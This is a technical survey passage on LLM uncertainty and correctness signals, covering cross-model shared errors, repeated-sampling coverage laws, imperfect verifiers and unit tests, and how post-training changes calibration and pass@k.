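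Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show how far difficulty alone can go in a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random success rate between 0 and 1 and used that rate as the confidence for every answer to the question. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. The exact AUROC is 5/6. A right answer comes from a question with success rate p with density 2p, and a wrong answer comes from a question with a lower success rate with probability 2p − p², so:

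AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

Pishehvar and colleagues also checked whether calling the larger model is worthwhile. Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that the larger model will fix the error. On GSM8K, the AUROC fell from 0.87 for the first task to 0.73 for the second, because the small model's answers also vary on questions that both models get wrong.

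On the arithmetic problems, a perfect choice between the two models would have beaten the large model alone by only two percentage points, so no signal could have shown a useful benefit. On GSM8K the possible gain was nine points. Sending the 56% of questions with the highest entropy to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone and 43.5% for sending a random 56%.

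Sampling costs can cancel such gains. If a large-model call costs γ times as much as a small-model sample, and the system draws k samples and passes on a share r of the questions, the average cost is:

cost per question = k + rγ

If γ is 12, the ratio of the models' sizes, the method uses 16.7 units of compute with ten samples and an r of 0.56, compared with 12 units for calling the large model every time. With five samples, it used 11.6 units and accuracy was still 52.0%, so it was more accurate than the large model and used slightly less compute.

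### Consulting a second model

A second model may not have the same misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. The gains across models and datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

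Much of the benefit may come from using a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on a 70B Llama model reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when the two were combined. With a 72B Qwen model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model's probe. But using a different model also helps somewhat, even when its probe is weaker. Adding a probe on a 3B Llama model raised the score to 0.845, although that probe alone scored only 0.813.

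Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score a model's answer without labels by having a second model read it once. The score is the second model's perplexity, which is high when that model gives the answer's tokens low probability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's tokens.

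The advantage was much less consistent on other tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B checked a 1B Llama model's answers on TriviaQA with supporting text, Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.69, while the Llama model's own perplexity reached 0.81. Gorbett and Jana note that semantic entropy and a comparison with the second model's own answer can score higher than their method, but take 10 to 100 times as much compute because they require generating more text.

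### How often models share errors

The 9.6% overlap suggests that two models rarely repeat the same mistake, but other studies find that models share many errors. In Ding's data, confident errors recurred across companies more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random choice would give a match one third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer matched more often than others, and so did more accurate models.

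*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on math and other subjects. The two studies' figures have different denominators.

| Study | Out of | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Questions on which one model repeats an error | The other model repeats the same error | 9.6% |
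| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Questions that two closely related Llama models both got wrong | Same wrong option | 97% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Wrong answers to the same question | Same wrong option | 87% |
| Chen | All MATH-500 questions with complete data | All 67 models wrong, with any answer | 5.2% |

The figure in the first row can be low even when the figures in the next two are high. Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. Model B answers 80 of them correctly, gives A's wrong answer on 16 and gives a different wrong answer on 4. B shares 16% of A's errors, but their answers match on 80% of the questions both get wrong. If B gives the shared wrong answer in every sample on only 10 of the 16 questions, Tan and colleagues' measure would be 10%.

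The 16% is useful for estimating how often a second model would expose A's errors. But someone who has already seen the models agree needs to know how often agreed answers are wrong, which also depends on how many questions both models get right.

The answer format affects the figures too. Multiple-choice questions limit wrong answers to a few options, which question writers often choose to match common mistakes. Trivia questions allow many different wrong answers. The forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* are differences between probabilities and outcomes, so their correlation does not measure how often models give the same wrong answer.

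Chen's results show that a multiple-choice format can also hide shared failures. When many models answer a four-option question, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck. When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions without options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. A panel of language models graded these answers, so some of the failures could be grading errors. The models may also have given different wrong answers to the same question, and that disagreement would alert a user.

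For MATH-500, Chen calculated how often all 67 models would fail on the same question if one common factor, such as difficulty, explained the correlations between pairs of models. The predicted rate was 2.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. The excess is uncertain because it rests on only 17 questions, and faulty answer keys could contribute to it. It still shows that pairwise correlations can underestimate how often a whole group fails. When every model gets a question wrong, no vote or choice among their answers can be right.

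A majority vote can also be wrong when some models answer correctly. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This happened partly because the models shared errors and partly because each weaker model's vote counted as much as the best model's.

### Choosing the second model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then:

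P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. Under these conditions, a more accurate second model helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

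Gorbett and colleagues found evidence for this when they tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, mainly using probes to read each model's judgment. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

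They also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. The tester gives both models two contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers.

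### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several right answers, disagreement among samples does not necessarily indicate error. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Twelve samples name ibuprofen, six name acetaminophen and two are wrong. The success rate is 0.9, but agreement, the share of samples giving the most common answer, is only 0.6. Using an answer's share of the samples as its confidence score would give acetaminophen 0.3, even though it is correct.

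MACE, a set of 12,000 questions each with one, two, four or six right answers, was built to measure this effect. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers but barely changes the wording. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
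| Agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Agreement was three points above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Stated confidence hardly changed, but it was far too high throughout. Agreement fell by 15 points for the 70B model and 6 points for the 8B version. The larger model appears able to give more of the right answers, so its outputs vary more.

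Agreement is also worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones when questions with different numbers of correct answers are mixed. A right answer to a question with six correct answers can have lower agreement than a wrong answer to a question with only one. The AUROC for agreement was 0.80 on single-answer questions and 0.75 when all four kinds of question were mixed. For semantic entropy, it fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

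Wang, Ni and colleagues propose measuring confidence by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled answers. If the answers are three drugs with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.8, even though no single drug has a probability above 0.3. Adding up each answer's share of the samples instead would require a cutoff, because the shares add up to 1 for every question.

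This method had an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixed questions, so it recovered only a little over a quarter of the AUROC that agreement had lost. On single-answer questions it did about as well as agreement. But the sum also includes wrong answers, so two wrong answers with a probability of 0.4 each produce the same confidence of 0.8 as two right answers with those probabilities. The method also doesn't correct for repeated errors, since a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 still gets a confidence of at least 0.95.

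### Paraphrases and open-ended tasks

Extra detail can make right answers look different even when a question has only one right answer. Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. Their software grouped answers together only if they entailed each other, and a short answer does not entail a longer one's extra claims. The measured entropy was at its maximum even though nearly all samples named the same city.

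They solved this by extracting a short final answer from each sample and comparing the answers. This correction is sensible for choosing when to call a larger model on simple questions. But it could remove a useful warning if the goal is to check the full text, because the invented details were errors that did vary between samples.

Longer tasks make it harder to decide which parts of the outputs should agree. A request for a travel plan or an essay has too many acceptable responses to list, and two good ones may have little in common. Wang, Ni and colleagues excluded even short questions such as "Tell me a great scientist in 2025" from MACE because nobody could write a complete answer key. Their results, like those of Phillips and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, therefore apply to short factual answers. For an open-ended task, disagreement over the whole text is weak evidence of error,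 but a user can still compare parts that should be the same each time, such as a date or the total of a budget.

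## Experiments with many attempts per problem

A correct answer that a model gives once in a thousand samples will almost never win a majority vote, but someone who can check every sample can still find it. Drawing thousands of samples is therefore worthwhile only if rare correct answers turn up often enough and there is a way to recognize them.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and formal proofs (MiniF2F). Coverage, which is the same as pass@k, kept rising from one sample to 10,000. Some of the sharpest gains came from small models. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. However, eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems,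 even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

The experiments also included SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, where a model has to edit the code so that the project's unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than using a stronger model. With the same agent software, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39.

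The math scores count only final answers, so lucky guesses could inflate them. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct GSM8K answers, and judged over 90% valid. On problems the model solved in 10% or fewer of its attempts, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. This is good evidence against guessing by that model on easy math, but it does not extend to Pythia-160M's 57% score on much harder problems.

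### Why the average improves slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a simple formula, in which a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) is close to the share of problems still unsolved. That share then follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in k divides it by 10^b.

The average failure rate across problems falls surprisingly slowly as the number of attempts k grows, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 0.05, this chance is 60% after 10 attempts, 0.6% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall on individual math problems.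 The average falls more slowly because a few problems have very small success rates.

The table shows how this works on an invented benchmark of 1,000 problems, most of them easy. (Each figure is rounded separately.)

| Success rate | Problems | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 53.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
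| 0.0005 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 64.3 | 6.9 | 0.7 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the number of unsolved problems by about ten, which is a power law with b close to 1. After 10 attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate of 0.05. After 100, most have a success rate of 0.005. The number of unsolved problems in each group falls exponentially, but a smaller group of harder problems always remains.

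Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more problems with tiny success rates. They also explain an exception from research on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Repeated attacks on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law because none of the 159 test requests had a very low success rate.

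Real benchmarks can have many problems that a model almost never solves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed the MATH samples from Brown and colleagues and found 44 such problems out of 128 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's average success rate across all 128 was 27%. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the actual coverage was 61%.

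Coverage is hard to forecast because it depends on success rates too small to measure. A problem with no successes in 100 samples could have a success rate of one in a thousand or one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates, treating the rates for such problems only as somewhere below the measurable range. On simulated data, their estimates of b had about a tenth of the error of estimates from fitting a line to the coverage curve. The advantage is less clear on real data. When Iyengar used a related method to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 samples from only 32, the average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary power-law fit.

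The hardest problems can also use up most of the available attempts. Working on each problem in the table until it is solved would take 7,400 attempts on average, and the hardest problem would account for 2,000 of those, more than the 900 easiest combined. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to try each problem once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. In the table, the first round of 1,000 attempts would already solve about 455 problems. Their proof also covers verifiers that make mistakes, as long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 1.

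### Choosing an answer without a verifier

Unit tests and proof checkers can pick out correct code and formal proofs, but answers to GSM8K and MATH problems can be checked only against the answer key. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, the answer with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH.

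| Samples | Coverage | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

The curves separate because the extra coverage comes from rare correct answers. In 10,000 samples, a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 appears about ten times. That is enough for coverage, but too few for voting to select it over a wrong answer that appears 3,000 times.

A reward model could in principle find those ten correct answers, but drawing more samples also produces more wrong answers that happen to score well. Iyengar shows that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share varies greatly between benchmarks. When the score combined many reward models and language-model judges, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on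 MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA. A single call to one judge did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers in Iyengar's data, a third were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one call changed MATH-500 accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where most of the judges were less likely to mark a wrong answer correct, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples per question.

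### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests are also imperfect, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and a fraction f of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first program that passes. The probability that any one attempt passes is s = p + f(1 − p). Attempt number i gives the user a correct program only if the previous i − 1 attempts all failed the tests, so this has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) × p. Adding up the first k attempts gives:

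P(user gets a correct program) = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

As k grows, this approaches p/s, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Iyengar derives a more general version that also covers tests that reject correct programs. The table uses f = 0.1 and compares two problems, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.01.

| Attempts | p = 0.2: coverage | p = 0.2: user gets a correct program | p = 0.01: coverage | p = 0.01: user gets a correct program |
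|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 71% | 63% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | over 99.9% | 9% |

Coverage approaches 100% on both problems, but on the harder one, 91% of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, and making more attempts can't change that share.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this limit on real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests from HumanEval, the 164 programming problems written for Codex, then used a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Even with unlimited sampling, several weak models could not have matched one GPT-4o attempt, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's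 first attempts.

Iyengar's results seem to contradict this, but the two studies use different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Across 17 models, this share was larger for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The other study measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which can be smaller for a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

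Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were wrong more often when the user allowed more attempts. The model solves easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where accepted programs are more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found more errors on problems that had needed more attempts.

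If bugs do harm, it can be better to stop after a certain number of attempts. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and giving up scores 0. The user faces one of the two problems in the table, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. An attempt at the easier problem gains 0.12 points on average (0.20 − 0.08), and an attempt at the harder one loses 0.089 (0.010 − 0.099). The first two attempts are worth making. After two failures, the problem is likely enough to be the harder one that a third attempt would lose points on average. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower penalties, it was often much higher for the Code Llama models.

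Rejecting correct programs does less damage, since the user can try again. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected supposedly correct solutions. But these rejections matter when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of GitHub issues, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

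When a benchmark uses the same tests to choose and grade programs, it counts incorrect programs that pass as correct. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is therefore the share of issues with at least one program that passed the tests, and some of those programs may not have fixed the issue. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same program, which makes a lucky pass more likely in 250 attempts. Removing those issues gave similar results.

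### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs largely avoid this problem. In the proof language Lean, a small program checks every step, so a wrong proof fails no matter how many attempts a model makes. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not express the intended problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model could resolve a conjecture by proving or disproving it. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. Over further attempts with varying budgets and settings, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total. It resolved two of the five on every attempt (6 of 6 and 4 of 4) and the other three on 2 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 3 attempts. All these attempts together cost over $220,000.

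Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, but two to five attempts per conjecture are too few to show that more attempts would also have failed. A model that succeeds on one third of its attempts would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, these proofs solved many of the 68 problems.

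Checking proofs written in ordinary language takes far more work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty expert referees graded 39 written proofs, with two or three referees per proof. At that rate, checking 10,000 samples for a single problem would be impractical. Questions such as which medical treatment to choose or how an election will turn out may have no reliable check when the user needs the answer.

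### Hard math problems solved at least once

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard math problems with answers that a program can compare to a key. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing rarely works. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, gave these results:

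| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that further runs would not raise the share of problems GPT-5 solved at least once above 50%. Adding almost a hundred runs of other models and setups raised the combined share to 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs had solved only one problem that no other run solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model or setup did, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems.

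To test the estimate for GPT-5, Epoch AI gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. This rules out a large supply of problems just out of reach, but it doesn't rule out very small success rates. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The success rate is 1 in 1,024, so there is an 88% chance that 132 attempts would all fail.

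Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems. It solved only four problems in both runs, so it solved eight different problems in total.

By June 2026, newer models had scored well above the 70% estimated for the 2025 models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 87% on Tiers 1–3. Part of the difference comes from corrections to the benchmark, which raised scores across the board. An audit had found errors in 42% of the problems, while the 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in only 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves a problem in every run can appear unable to solve it.

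### How many runs a ranking needs

Small differences between models are hard to measure, even with dozens of runs. *Don't Pass@k* ranks 11 models on four math competitions, using 80 samples per question, and measures how many samples a ranking needs before it settles on the final ranking by average accuracy. On HMMT 2025, this took an average of 44 samples when ranking by average accuracy and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, it took 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average accuracy had not settled after 80.

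This comparison favors average accuracy because average accuracy also determined the final ranking. Pass@8 measures the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, so it could rank two models differently even with unlimited data. Still, the results show that pass@k with a few samples is a poor way to find out which model has the higher pass@1.

*Don't Pass@k* recommends a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the results. For a question with c correct answers in n samples, the estimate is:

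estimated success rate = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one success and one failure to the data. If m is the estimate, its variance is m(1 − m) / (n + 3). Suppose two models, X and Y, answer three questions ten times each.

| Question | X: correct | X: estimate | Y: correct | Y: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 0.917 | 10 of 10 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.583 | 9 of 10 | 0.833 |
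| 3 | 0 of 10 | 0.083 | 1 of 10 | 0.167 |
| **Average** | 53% | 0.528 | 67% | 0.639 |

Adding the three variances, dividing by 3² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of each average, which is 0.058 for X and 0.055 for Y. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.41 to 0.64 for X and 0.53 to 0.75 for Y. The difference between the averages is 0.111, with a standard deviation of 0.080. The probability that Y is really better on these questions is therefore about 92%, which falls short of 95% confidence even though the raw scores differ by 13 percentage points.

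The estimates always rank models in the same order as their average accuracy, as long as every model has the same number of samples. Their practical benefit is an interval that, unlike the usual standard error, does not shrink to zero when a model fails every time. The starting assumption noticeably affects the estimates when there are few samples. A model that failed all ten attempts at every question would still have an estimated accuracy of 8.3%.

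Telling similar models apart can take far more samples than most evaluations use. In a simulation of two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 samples per question put them in the right order 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 samples per question, or almost 6,000 answers from each model. On AIME 2025, 20 real models had only 11 distinct ranks after 80 samples per question, because many of the differences were too small to be reliable. Even a reliable difference applies only to the questions in the test, and different questions could reverse the order.

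## How post-training changes agreement, calibration and pass@k

Most of the models in the preceding experiments started as base models, which learn only to predict text, and then went through post-training, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, a model still learns to predict text, but the text consists of example responses. In preference training, it learns to write the kinds of responses that people or other models preferred in comparisons. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it answers questions and earns a reward when a program marks the answer correct. These steps can change agreement and accuracy by different amounts, so agreement may be a good guide to correctness before post-training but a poor one afterwards.

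### Why a base model's agreement can match its accuracy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why the agreement among a base model's repeated answers should match the accuracy of its majority answers.

Their argument starts with a model that fails this condition. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. The training of a base model minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Its average loss per question is:

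−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model gave the same answer only 60% of the time, the loss would be lower:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

Training should therefore lower the model's confidence to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment to the probability of its most common answer, based on that probability's current value, would lower its loss.

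The next step is to assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work has proved only a weaker version of this assumption.

An answer that means "Paris" can begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To make all such answers less likely, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it must estimate beforehand how likely it is to give an answer that means "Paris". It needs no information about whether "Paris" is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every token, a small addition to the model is enough to make the adjustment. They have not proved that training would produce this addition.

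The argument implies that base models should be well calibrated when they answer directly. It does not apply when a model reasons at length first, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. It also does not apply after preference training or reinforcement learning, which optimize something other than predicting text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the original objective, so models should stay calibrated after it.

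### Calibration before and after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets (GSM8K and a harder set of mostly competition-level problems) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they drew 50 samples at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and compared agreement with the accuracy of the most common answer.

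| Model | Direct answers | Reasoning first, on math |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on the harder set |

Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and it made no difference whether they answered in a word or in a full sentence.

Base models that reason before answering are underconfident because their correct answers often have only a weak plurality of the samples. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up far less than 100% of the samples. This fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that wrong answers are spread across many different values. A user who read agreement as the probability of being correct would distrust many correct answers in this case.

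Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. This needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own output. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on could learn the distribution well. The prediction was hardest when the model reasoned before answering, because the add-on had to predict the final answer without the reasoning.

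One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training, was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single family of small models.

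In other studies, GPT-4.1 fits the pattern of overconfidence after post-training, but o1-preview does not, since its answer frequency on SimpleQA roughly matched its accuracy. The theory gives a reason to expect calibration in base models but none to expect it in post-trained models, though it does not rule it out there.

High accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be on average. If its majority answers are right 95% of the time, its average agreement can exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points. A post-trained model can therefore look well calibrated on an easy benchmark and still be badly overconfident on a hard one.

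The argument that base models are calibrated assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in human writing is often wrong.

### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

Post-training also changes how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For math, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that already had some post-training.

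With one sample per problem, the post-trained models did better than their base models. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

Within a single training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. This can happen when a model solves some problems more reliably but stops solving others. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems with success rates near 1, fewer with low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more at zero. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model had also solved nearly all the problems that a trained model solved at least once.

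Yue and colleagues checked several possible explanations. Training makes outputs less varied, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind the base model. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of eight also helped only slightly. They tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

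Post-training can raise pass@k at large k when it brings in information from outside the model, as in distillation, where a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

The sampling settings may explain part of the loss. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If training raises one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.96, top-p removes every alternative at that step, so a rare answer that depends on one of them can no longer be sampled. Both models were sampled with the same settings, but the cut-off can remove more from the model whose distribution is more concentrated.

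Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. One piece of evidence is that a base model assigned fairly high probability to solutions written by its RL-trained version. That test covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

### Counting only valid reasoning

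On math problems with short answers, a base model could reach a high pass@k by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had a valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

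Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as correct only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning written before the answer) are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The trained version scored higher at every k up to 1,024.

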